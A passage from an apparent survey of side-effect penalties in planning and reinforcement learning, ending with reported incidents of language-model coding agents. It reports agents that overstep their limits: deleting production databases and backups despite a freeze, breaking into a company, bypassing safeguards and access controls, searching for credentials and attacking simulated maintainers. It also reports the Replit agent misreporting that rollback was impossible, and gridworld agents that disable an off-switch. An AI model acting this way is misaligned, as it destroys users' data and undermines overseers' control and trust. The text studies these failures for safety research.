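The main objection to attaching a penalty to a norm is that it invites violation. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) notes that a rational agent can choose to violate a norm if it loses less than it gains by doing so. Panagiotidi's delivery agent does this when it drives the wrong way to save time. A cost-minimising planner only adds the penalty to the plan's total cost, whereas people may treat a fine as a reason not to do something.

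The problem is worse if the agent accounts for the chance of escaping punishment. Winikoff and colleagues include the likelihood of a fine when they estimate its cost. A fine of 100 with a 1% chance of detection then has an expected cost of 1, so an agent could reduce the expected cost of a violation by hiding it. They also have the agent consider other factors, such as loss of reputation and the public good, because people do not just compare the price of a ticket with a fine. A designer can avoid the incentive to hide violations by charging the full penalty whenever the agent's model predicts one, whether or not anyone would notice.

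Penalizing a softbot also does not by itself help the victim. The softbot has no money, and the 50 in the disk example is just a number in its planner. Sam gets a message, but his data is still gone. A repair norm could require the softbot to restore the file, but only if a copy existed.

Rigid norms can leave an agent with no plan, which is the argument for using penalties for violations instead. This matters most when doing nothing is harmful, as it may be for the firefighter, but also when norms conflict. If the administrator requires the softbot to keep disk use below 90% and Sam forbids it to delete his files, a planner that treats both as hard constraints may find no solution. With penalties, it can choose the less serious violation and then carry out any repair.

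In the disk example, however, finding no plan is a reasonable result. The softbot can report that the tape drive is broken, and the user can ask Sam whether he still needs data.csv. As with the user's own files, a wrong refusal does less harm than a wrong deletion. This favours a hard ban on destroying other people's only copies, and penalties for violations that the softbot can repair, such as sending a notice late.

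A planner can also allow violations without measuring them all on one scale. *Severity-Sensitive Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Planning* ranks obligations by how serious it is to violate them, so that an agent can avoid critical failures and minimize lesser ones. Someone still has to choose the ranking, but doesn't have to decide how many late notices are as bad as one lost file.

Another option is to limit the number of sanctions. Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, consider norms with a condition, a deadline and a sanction. Panagiotidi describes their method as checking behaviour against a limit on how often each sanction may occur. For a softbot, the limits could be two late notices and no deletions of Sam's files. She objects that the method only verifies behaviour and does not help the agent construct a better plan. To help with construction, a planner could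 count sanctions as it searches and discard any plan that exceeds a limit.

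## Penalties for side effects

A norm protects Sam's file only if somebody has thought to write that norm, and the same is true of most constraints in the earlier sections. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues raised this problem again for agents that learn from rewards. Their example is a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can penalize breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and listing every such disruption may not be feasible.

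An agent whose objective covers only one aspect of a large environment has no reason to spare the rest, so it may cause major damage for a tiny gain. The goal *space* in the disk domain has the same defect. Amodei and colleagues saw two reasons to look for a general remedy. First, the current state of the world may reflect what people want, so changes to it are more likely to be bad than good. Second, side effects are similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, for example. An agent penalized for changing its environment might therefore avoid many kinds of damage that nobody has specified.

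"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discusses penalising "empowerment", a measure of how precisely an agent can control its future. But a button that cuts the power to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent either presses it or doesn't. The penalty might also lead an agent to destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

### What the agent compares the world with

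Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split a penalty for change into two parts. The baseline is the state with which the agent compares the present one, and the deviation measure *d* is a number for how far the present state has departed from it. At each step the agent receives

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − β · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁),

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s*′ is the baseline state and β is the weight of the penalty. An agent with a suitable β will break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward is large, but it will walk around a vase, because the shortcut saves only a little time. A hard constraint against irreversible change would forbid the omelette at any reward.

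| Baseline | The agent compares the present with | Fault it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world when the agent began | interference with other people's changes |
| Inaction | the world if the agent had never acted | offsetting, or undoing its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | the world if the agent had skipped its last action | ignoring delayed effects |

Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant to show interference. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who eats it. Nobody can bring the dish back, so an agent with the starting-state baseline receives a penalty when the customer eats. It therefore takes the sushi off the belt on its way to its goal. A softbot with this baseline might similarly revoke Sam's permission to delete his own old drafts.

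In their test for offsetting, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the inaction baseline keeps penalizing the agent for as long as the vase is intact. The agent therefore takes the vase off, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a softbot might protect data.csv from a midnight clean-up job, then delete the file once it has its reward.

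*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline to avoid this. It penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. But comparing only the states immediately after acting and not acting misses delayed effects. Suppose a softbot schedules a file for deletion at midnight. The file is still there immediately afterwards, and at midnight it disappears whether or not the softbot acts, so the deletion is never penalized.

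The remedy is to compare two predictions, called inaction rollouts, in which the agent does nothing more. One starts from the state after the action and the other from the baseline. The file disappears only in the first, so the softbot is penalized when it schedules the deletion. Turner and colleagues compare the predictions at a single later moment, which is simple but misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later moment and give more distant moments less weight.

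Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A car on a winding road will crash if the driver stops steering. An agent driving it would receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, because the crash in the inaction baseline is worse. A designer could replace inaction with a sensible default, such as following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues note that it is hard to define one that works for every task.

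### How dont-disturb avoids interference

A dont-disturb constraint also refers to the starting state, but it gives the softbot no reason to interfere with Sam. Weld and Etzioni's planner checks only the effects of actions it is about to add to its own plan, so it does not check Sam's deletion of his drafts. An agent with a starting-state penalty does better if it stops him. The incentive to interfere therefore comes from penalizing the agent for the state of the world, regardless of who changed it, and the formal definition of dont-disturb has the same weakness.

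The planner resembles an agent with the stepwise baseline in that it judges each action by what that action changes. However, the starting state determines which files the planner protects, while the stepwise baseline is updated as the world changes and so covers a file that Sam saved a minute ago.

Offsetting is less of a danger in classical planning because the goal has to be true when the plan ends. A softbot with the goal of keeping data.csv cannot achieve it by rescuing the file and then deleting it. Some offsetting is desirable. Under a restore constraint, a softbot that has uncompressed a file to print it should compress it again. The stepwise baseline gives no incentive to do this, because the agent has already been penalized for uncompressing the file and compressing it does not cancel that penalty. If the deviation measure counts every change, good or bad, compressing the file adds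 a second penalty.

### Relative reachability

The simplest deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*:

*R*(*x*; *y*) = the largest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve,

where *N* is the number of steps the policy takes to get from *x* to *y*. If γ is 1, this is the probability of ever getting there. If γ is smaller, a long route counts for less. The unreachability penalty is 1 − *R*(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ).

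This penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the agent pays the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which averages the loss over all states:

*d*(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ) = (1/|*S*|) Σₛ max(*R*(*s*′ₜ; *s*) − *R*(*s*ₜ; *s*), 0).

The disk domain shows the difference. To keep the numbers small, take γ = 1, compare with the starting state, and consider only whether each file is on disk and whether it is on tape. Three files then give 4³ = 64 states. The softbot can reach 32 of them from the starting state, because it cannot erase the tape copy of log.old.

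| Plan | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| rm(log.old) | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| backup(paper.tex), rm(paper.tex) | 16 | 1 | 16/64 = 0.25 |
| rm(paper.tex) | 8 | 1 | 24/64 = 0.375 |
| rm(paper.tex), rm(data.csv) | 2 | 1 | 30/64 = 0.47 |

Relative reachability ranks these plans sensibly, even without information that backups matter. It still penalizes making the backup, because the softbot cannot remove the copy afterwards. The unreachability penalty is the same for the last three plans.

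The exact measure is impractical outside toy problems because it requires computing how reachable every state is from every other. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead. They also suggest weighting the states, because people care more about reaching some than others.

### Attainable utility

Turner and colleagues measure what the agent could still achieve, instead of where it could still go. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions *R*₁, …, *R*ₙ, each of which stands for some other task. For each one, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that task as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the definitions are

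Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|,
Scale(*s*) = Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅),
*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*).

AUP stands for attainable utility preservation. Here λ has the same role as β. Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose the softbot receives a reward of 1 for freeing space and has three auxiliary tasks, each of which is to have a particular file on disk. Ignoring discounting, each task is worth 1 if the softbot can still achieve it and 0 otherwise. Deleting the only copy of paper.tex changes one of the three values. With λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, the softbot then receives 1 − 0.67 × 1/3, or about 0.78. Deleting log.old changes none of the values, because the softbot can retrieve the file, and neither does deleting paper.tex after backing it up. In both cases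 the softbot receives the full reward of 1.

The softbot therefore avoids the destructive command as long as it has an alternative. If rm(paper.tex) were the only way to free space, the softbot would still run it and delete the paper, because 0.78 is better than the 0 it gets for doing nothing. A dont-disturb constraint would prevent this. With a penalty, the designer would have to raise λ above 3, but a high λ can also stop an agent from doing its task at all. In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer earn any auxiliary reward. The net reward for finishing was 1 − λ, so agents with λ above 1 never finished.

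The auxiliary tasks don't have to resemble what the user wants. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, usually 30 at a time, and found that five were enough. They argue that serious damage interferes with many goals at once, so an agent that stays able to achieve arbitrary goals will usually stay able to achieve the right one. This is plausible for a board with a few dozen states, where a random reward function gives every state a value, but on a real disk, a handful of random goals might never involve paper.tex.

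Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while attainable utility also penalizes gains. Turner and colleagues chose to include gains because an agent might disable its off-switch when its designers are about to shut it down. The agent could then achieve far more than if it had done nothing, and a measure that counts only losses would not penalize this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting gains also penalizes the agent for improvements that people would welcome.

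### Results in gridworlds

Both groups tested their penalties in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. Turner and colleagues used five, each with one thing the agent should not do: push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. They also changed one design choice at a time to find out which ones mattered.

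| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP with inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
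| AUP without a model of the world | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The failures match the faults of each baseline. The agent without a penalty passes the last two tests because it has no reason to touch the vase again or go near the pallet, so a badly designed penalty can be worse than none. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses. If they are right, these two choices matter more than whether the penalty measures reachability or utility.

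The tests by Krakovna and colleagues support the same conclusion. With the stepwise baseline and either measure, the agent avoided interference and offsetting, and did not move a box into a corner from which it could not recover it. The unreachability penalty failed the box test with every baseline, because any move of the box was irreversible and so received the maximum penalty.

These results show what causes particular faults, but they are weak evidence that the penalties would work elsewhere. Most of Turner and colleagues' agents had a perfect model of the board, and the version that learned without one failed the off-switch test. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of the designer's true preferences. Outside an experiment, a designer with such a measure could use it as the reward.

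Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) review later work in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*. In 2019, Shah and colleagues inferred people's preferences from the starting state, assuming that people had already arranged it to suit themselves. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed an extra reward for keeping future tasks possible. In 2021, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans warned that an agent's behaviour is sensitive to the baseline and the deviation measure, and that designing a good penalty requires knowledge of how the environment works.

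Researchers are also still studying how to choose λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the *Q*-values in attainable utility with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent is running. It uses conformal methods, statistical techniques that can keep an error rate near a chosen level without a detailed model of where the errors come from. Unlike a fixed λ, this provides a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. A rate is a reasonable target for small, frequent errors, but it is less reassuring when a single error is serious, since a softbot that loses only one file in a thousand may still lose someone's thesis.

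### Preserving other people's goals and plans

Klassen and colleagues brought the idea of preserving future options into classical planning in 2022. They also changed whose options count. A tall robot that puts a tool on a high shelf can still reach it, so a measure of the robot's own abilities finds nothing wrong, but shorter users have lost the tool. Their planner therefore considers what other agents could do after the plan ends. It can use any of three counts:

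- A fluent side effect is a fluent outside the goal whose value the plan changes.
- A goal side effect is a goal that some agent could have achieved at the start but cannot achieve after the plan.
- A policy side effect is a goal that an agent's existing policy would have achieved at the start but no longer achieves.

Each goal or policy can have a weight, and the planner minimises the total weight of the goals or policies its plan blocks. If each weight is the probability that a goal will come up next, the best plan is the one least likely to obstruct whoever acts next.

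Suppose the user of the disk domain may later want to print paper.tex or data.csv, and she habitually just runs the print command. That command works only if the file is on disk and uncompressed. All the weights are 1.

| Plan | Fluent side effects | Goal side effects | Policy side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| rm(paper.tex) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| backup(paper.tex), rm(paper.tex) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| compress(data.csv) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
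| rm(log.old) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Counting fluent side effects favours deleting the paper without a backup, as in the first section. Counting goal side effects favours backing it up first, because the user can then retrieve the paper from tape and print it. Counting policy side effects also includes the nuisance that her usual command will fail, but gives it the same weight as losing the paper, so a planner that counts only policy side effects could choose either of the first two plans. Any goal side effect is also a policy side effect for every policy that would have achieved the goal, but a policy side effect isn't always a goal side effect.

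### Turning goal side effects into a planning problem

Klassen and colleagues compile each count into an ordinary planning problem in which actions have costs. For goal side effects, the compiled plan continues past the user's request and tries out the later goals in the planner's model:

1. The softbot's own actions come first, until *space* is true.
2. A special "clone" action copies the value of every fluent. After it, the softbot's part of the plan is over.
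3. A "reset" action restores the copied state and hands the turn to an agent with a possible future goal, here the user who wants to print paper.tex.
4. The planner looks for actions by which she can reach that goal. If it finds some, it adds a "check" action, which costs nothing. If not, it adds a "cross" action, whose cost is the weight of the goal.
5. The planner repeats steps 3 and 4 for every other goal on the list.

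If the softbot began with rm(paper.tex), no sequence of actions prints the paper, so the planner has to use a cross and the total cost is 1. If it began with backup(paper.tex), the user's part of the plan is retrieve(paper.tex), print(paper.tex) and then a check. After another reset, she prints data.csv. The total cost is 0, so a planner that minimises cost prefers the backup. Only the softbot's own actions run on the real disk.

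In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove that a compiled plan always costs at least as much as the goal side effects of its first part. They also prove that every ordinary plan has a compiled version that costs exactly as much as the ordinary plan's goal side effects. The lowest-cost compiled plans therefore begin with plans that minimize goal side effects.

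### The wildlife experiment

The main test domain is a grid with a robot truck, a beaver and a raccoon. The truck has to reach a factory, but it leaks oil on every cell it touches, and the animals cannot enter an oily cell. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells.

| The planner minimises | Fluents changed | Policies blocked | Goals blocked | Planning time |
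|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond reaching the factory | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| Changed fluents | 13 | 3 | 3 | 20.2 s |
| Blocked policies | not given | 1 | not given | 6.5 s |
| Blocked goals | not given | not given | 1 | 38.0 s |

Reducing the number of changed fluents from 17 to 13 did not help the animals, whereas the planner that counted goals left only one of three goals out of reach but took 38 seconds instead of half a second. Part of the extra time may be due to the different planner that Klassen and colleagues had to use for the goal version, because its "clone" and "reset" actions have conditional effects.

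They also adapted three standard domains, about aircraft, floor-painting robots and warehouse hoists. The ordinary plan blocked no goals in seven of the eleven problems in these domains, but in one of the seven, a floor-painting problem, the plan that changed the fewest fluents blocked one goal. In the other four problems, counting fluents removed the blocked goals just as well as counting goals did. Counting goals therefore did better than counting fluents in only one problem outside the wildlife domain. Counting policies had a broader advantage. In the floor-painting problem, for example, the ordinary plan blocked four policies, the plan that changed the fewest fluents blocked three, and the plan that minimised blocked policies blocked none.

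Compilation scales badly. When the researchers tripled the number of objects in a warehouse problem by adding irrelevant ones, the time to compile the goal version rose from 0.9 to 48.5 seconds. Most files on a real disk are also irrelevant to any one request.

The method looks ahead to only one further goal at a time, and it assumes that the other agents wait until the first has finished. A softbot could follow it and still make a private file public for an hour, because the method compares only what people can do after the plan ends. Somebody also has to list the goals. Klassen and colleagues warn that protecting the listed goals may lead a robot to obstruct unlisted ones, and that someone could reverse the method to find plans that hinder other people as much as possible.

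In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argue that such methods will matter more as programs learn planning models from data. A person who writes both the model and the goal usually knows which fluents the goal has to mention. With a learned model, the person writing the goal may not know that a fluent exists, or how small an object must be to count as "small" in the model. She may also expect the planner to use common sense. But a learned model may have a much larger vocabulary than one written for a single task, so it could contain the fluents a planner needs to detect a side effect.

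### Asking which changes matter

A softbot can also ask its user. Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed a way to do this in 2018, which Saisubramanian and colleagues summarise. The agent knows which features it may change and which it is unsure about, and it starts by assuming it may not change the uncertain ones. If it finds a policy that changes none of them, it acts without asking. Otherwise it asks about a limited number of features, chosen to minimise regret, which is how far its eventual policy might fall short of the best one the user would have allowed. A 2020 extension lets the agent detect when no safe policy exists and stop.

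If the user has said that she doesn't care about log.old, the softbot deletes it without asking. If log.old is already gone, every plan changes something that is locked, so the softbot might ask whether it may compress data.csv. This is far less tiresome for the user than confirming every command. But a question about a single feature can be hard to answer. For example, paper.tex may be removed from the disk only if there is a copy on tape. Answering yes would allow the softbot to remove it even without a copy, while answering no would forbid a safe plan.

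The softbot can ask such questions only about features in its model. Saisubramanian and colleagues study side effects that the model omits, such as a robot dirtying a rug by pushing a box across it. The agent learns about these after deployment. People can approve or correct its actions, demonstrate a better way or give it penalty signals, or the agent can explore by itself. It uses this feedback to learn to predict the penalty, then plans again.

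The task comes first. If *V*\* is the best expected reward for the task and δ is the "slack", the agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected side-effect penalty among those whose task reward is at least *V*\* − δ. For example, if the fastest route takes 20 minutes and the slack is 15%, the robot may take a route of up to 23 minutes to avoid the rug. This priority is the opposite of dont-disturb, which overrides the goal, and closer to restore, which yields to it. Putting the task first suits the problem because Saisubramanian and colleagues consider only side effects that are undesirable but tolerable. They accept that the order may have to change when safety is at stake. An agent that learns about side effects by exploring has to cause some of them first, which would be unacceptable for harms as serious as deleting a thesis.

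Their other proposal is for a person to change the environment, for instance by covering the rug or moving a vase into a corner. In a simulated room with 24 possible changes, the designer needed to watch at most five runs to find a change that prevented the damage. Learning from feedback failed there, partly because the agent's description of the world was too limited to represent what it had to avoid. The equivalent on a shared disk is to make paper.tex read-only before the softbot starts. This protects the file even if the softbot has no representation of a thesis, but the user has to foresee the danger, and a permanent change may interfere with later tasks or other agents.

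Some side effects become serious only when they accumulate. In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that splashes through puddles, which its passenger may tolerate once or twice but not all the way home. The designers of Electric Elves handled repeated delays by counting them in the penalty, but they had to know that delays were worth counting.

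Srivastava and colleagues instead have the agent learn what to count. It receives examples of whole journeys, each labelled with the severity of its side effects, and learns a small automaton that predicts the label. The planner then tracks the automaton's location alongside the world's state, much as it would for a PDDL3 trajectory constraint. The planner also limits how often each category of side effect may occur and how much task reward the agent may give up. The designer must still choose the high-level features that the automaton reads, such as "puddle" and "high speed".

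### Influence and resemblance

Much of this work resembles Weld and Etzioni's, but there is little sign that it grew out of theirs. Amodei and colleagues cite the 1994 paper once, in a survey of related efforts, where they describe it as an early call to formalise Asimov's First Law and say it deals mainly with classical planning. They do not mention it when they discuss side effects. For an earlier version of the problem, they cite an informal 2012 piece by Stuart Armstrong on "low impact agents".

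Krakovna and colleagues, Turner and colleagues, and Saisubramanian and colleagues do not cite the 1994 paper. Neither do Klassen and colleagues, although they work on the same kind of planning problem and discuss the same remedy of leaving the world as close as possible to how it was. They quote Amodei and colleagues and name the work on reachability and attainable utility as their inspiration, so the question seems to have returned to planning through machine learning. Some of these researchers may have read the 1994 paper anyway, but the resemblance is the only evidence that it influenced them. By contrast, the first PDDL manual, Pynadath and Tambe's work on adding constraints to Electric Elves, and Gordon's work on rechecking plans after learning all refer to Weld and Etzioni directly.

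Amodei and colleagues and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge one older debt to planning when they connect side effects with the frame problem. This problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is how to specify what an action leaves unchanged without listing every fact it does not affect. The STRIPS rule for unlisted fluents lets a planner predict that rm(paper.tex) will leave data.csv alone, but gives it no reason to prefer an action that leaves both files alone.

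## Language-model agents that delete files and databases

Language-model agents now do much of the work that Etzioni and his colleagues built Rodney to do. The user makes a request in ordinary language, and the agent runs commands, reads their output and decides what to run next. Some have destroyed data their users needed, much as the softbot did in the 1994 disk story.

### The Replit database

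Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a company that runs an online community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from a user's descriptions. People call this "vibe coding".

By the ninth day Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", under which the agent was to change nothing. The standing instructions in replit.md included the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) mentions another instruction, to show all proposed changes before making them. Lemkin also gave eleven warnings in capital letters, but accounts differ on what they forbade. SaaStr's own account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, describes them as part of the freeze. The Register's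 *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin on the warnings just after describing a different fault, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the production database, which held the service's live data. It had contained records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent's explanation that it ran the command "npm run db:push" because the database had appeared empty. According to that explanation, the agent treated the command as safe because Drizzle, a tool that changes a database's tables to match their description in the code, had reported "No changes detected".

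This explanation is the agent's own account, not a log, and it doesn't establish why the database looked empty. If it already looked empty before the agent ran the command, something else may have emptied it, or the queries may have been faulty. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", and many news reports repeated the word, but a language model can produce that sentence whatever the real cause was. Fortune (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirming that the agent, while working in development, "deleted data from the production database". According to SaaStr's account, this was possible because the test and live versions of the application shared a single database, which Lemkin had not expected.

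The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback function could not restore databases. He tried the rollback anyway and reported on 19 July that it had worked. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among those a rollback reverses. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Lemkin later told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known then what he had since learned.

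### What a dont-disturb check would have needed

The Replit agent most obviously lacked safety, one of the four qualities that Etzioni and Weld wanted in a softbot. It was not tidy either, since it left the database empty when a rollback could have restored it. Thrift is harder to judge. The Register reports that Lemkin ran up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days, but he wrote that he didn't mind.

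Weld and Etzioni's tape rule, translated to this case, would have allowed the deletion. Let live(*r*) mean that record *r* is in the production database, and checkpoint(*r*) that a saved version of the project contains it. The rule becomes

dont-disturb(live(*r*) or checkpoint(*r*)).

The rollback worked, so the restored records had been in a checkpoint all along, and deleting them from the live database did not make the condition false. A thesis on tape is just inconvenient to reach, but a service cannot run on records that exist only in a checkpoint, so the stricter constraint dont-disturb(live(*r*)) would have fitted better.

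With that constraint and a correct description of db:push, a planner would have detected the conflict. If the command drops a table and its records when the code no longer describes the table, the loss is a conditional effect. The planner can confront it by ensuring that the code describes every table before the command runs. If it can't, it has to refuse.

But a correct action model would not have been enough if the agent's queries really came back empty. The literal version of dont-disturb would then have protected no records, so the planner could have run the command. The more cautious version, which accounts for what the agent does not know, would still have protected them unless the agent took the empty result as proof that there were none.

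As its main remedy, Replit began giving each application separate development and production databases and restricting the agent to the development database by default. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent now reads live data through a read-only copy. This remedy does not depend on what the agent knows, because the agent, like ShopBot, is safer by being able to do less. Although the separation helps protect live data from the agent's commands, the agent can still write faulty code that damages the data once the user publishes it.

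Replit also promised a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr welcomed this in its account but doubted that the mode would enforce a freeze. Lemkin had reason to doubt it, since on 20 July the agent broke the freeze again, seconds after he posted that nobody could enforce one.

### A deletion that took the backups with it

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by lifeof_jer, describes how Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, deleted a company's production database in 2026 while running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With one request to Railway, the company that hosted the data, the agent deleted the database and all the backups stored with its storage volume in nine seconds. When asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The account comes from the customer, who blames both Cursor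 and Railway.

The tape rule would have worked here, as long as the description of the request was complete. Suppose the condition is live(*r*) or backup(*r*), and the description lists only the loss of the live records. The planner finds that backups exist and allows the request. If the description also lists the loss of the backups, the planner cannot satisfy the condition by making another backup first, because the request would delete that too. It has to refuse unless the condition also accepts a copy stored elsewhere, in which case it can export the data before deleting the volume.

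The agent lacked safety in Weld and Etzioni's 1994 sense, but a careful engineer could also make the mistake in the naive model, since most people expect a backup to survive when the original is deleted. Weld and Etzioni required every action description to list all the fluents that the action changes, and the naive model is missing one line, which would state that the deletion also removes the backup.

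Vanlightly compares the Replit deletion with a smaller one, in which Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, deleted files belonging to Anurag Gupta, who was only trying it out. Safety was again the missing quality. A dont-disturb constraint on uncopied files would cover such a loss whatever the files contained, as long as the command's description included their deletion.

### How OpenAI measures data loss

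OpenAI publishes a "system card" with each new model, which describes the model's risks and test results. These cards have covered data-destructive actions since at least November 2025, when the card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how innocent requests can lead a coding agent to destroy data. For example, an agent told to "clean the folder" may run "git clean -xfd", which deletes files that the version-control program Git is not tracking. Git's history serves as the backup tape here, but it generally has no copy of untracked files.

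OpenAI noticed that its Codex agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent for leaving those edits alone. It also added instructions to ask the user about such conflicts.

OpenAI measures how well a model preserves the user's changes and avoids accidental destruction. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* praises the progress from an early score of 66%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) adds a harder test. The agent works for a long time in a folder that the user is also editing, and must then undo its own changes while leaving the user's intact. The table combines that card's scores with figures for GPT-5.5 relayed by bayesiansapien (2026).

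| Measure | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action avoidance | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Perfect reversion of own changes | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| User's work preserved | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex improved on the first measure but did worse than its predecessor on the other two. One possible reason is that its training rewarded it for not reverting the user's edits, which an agent can achieve by never reverting anything. The harder test requires it to revert some changes and keep others, similar to the task in *EvoUndo* where full snapshots failed. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.4 to undo its own changes and protect simulated user work.

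If the last two rows are shares of the same runs, GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 mainly by removing its own changes more reliably. It cleaned up perfectly in 52% of runs, up from 18%, but kept the user's work in 57%, up only slightly from 53%. It still failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of runs.

These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because OpenAI chose difficult cases for the harder test. The GPT-5.4 card also does not give the number of cases or the severity of the failures, so a lost comment and a lost project may count the same. Even an agent with a 0.90 probability of handling each situation correctly would have about a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten independent situations like those in the first test. By contrast, a planner's check gives the same answer every time, though that answer may be wrong if the planner's model is wrong.

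OpenAI has kept the subject in its later cards, including OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*.

### Agents that go beyond the task

An agent can also do harm by accessing things its user never asked it to touch. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will go beyond what it is authorised to do when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in production, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

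The disk domain has an equivalent of the impossible task. If paper.tex is the only file, the compress command is missing and the tape drive is broken, a planner that follows the tape rule reports that it found no safe plan. An agent that exceeds its scope might instead find the password to Sam's account and delete his files. Dont-disturb would prevent this only if someone had written a condition that also covered Sam's files.

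OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Astra is less likely to cause data loss, make unauthorised transactions or bypass controls in realistic office tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a simulation of 54,218 tasks, 34 of Astra's actions received a severity rating of three or higher, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra changed a deployment script to bypass a production safeguard. In another, it created users directly in a database, bypassing the application's access controls. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials.

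However, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported on 28 September 2026 that in its independent simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems depend on. According to Socket, the targets were simulated maintainers of open-source software.

Both results can be correct, since the settings differ, but a score of 0% in one test did not carry over to the other. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* argues more generally against inferring a model's alignment from its behavior in everyday tasks. This objection is especially strong for rare, serious harms, because few everyday tasks give an agent a reason to attack anything, and a good average matters least in the tasks that do.

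### Commands without a list of effects

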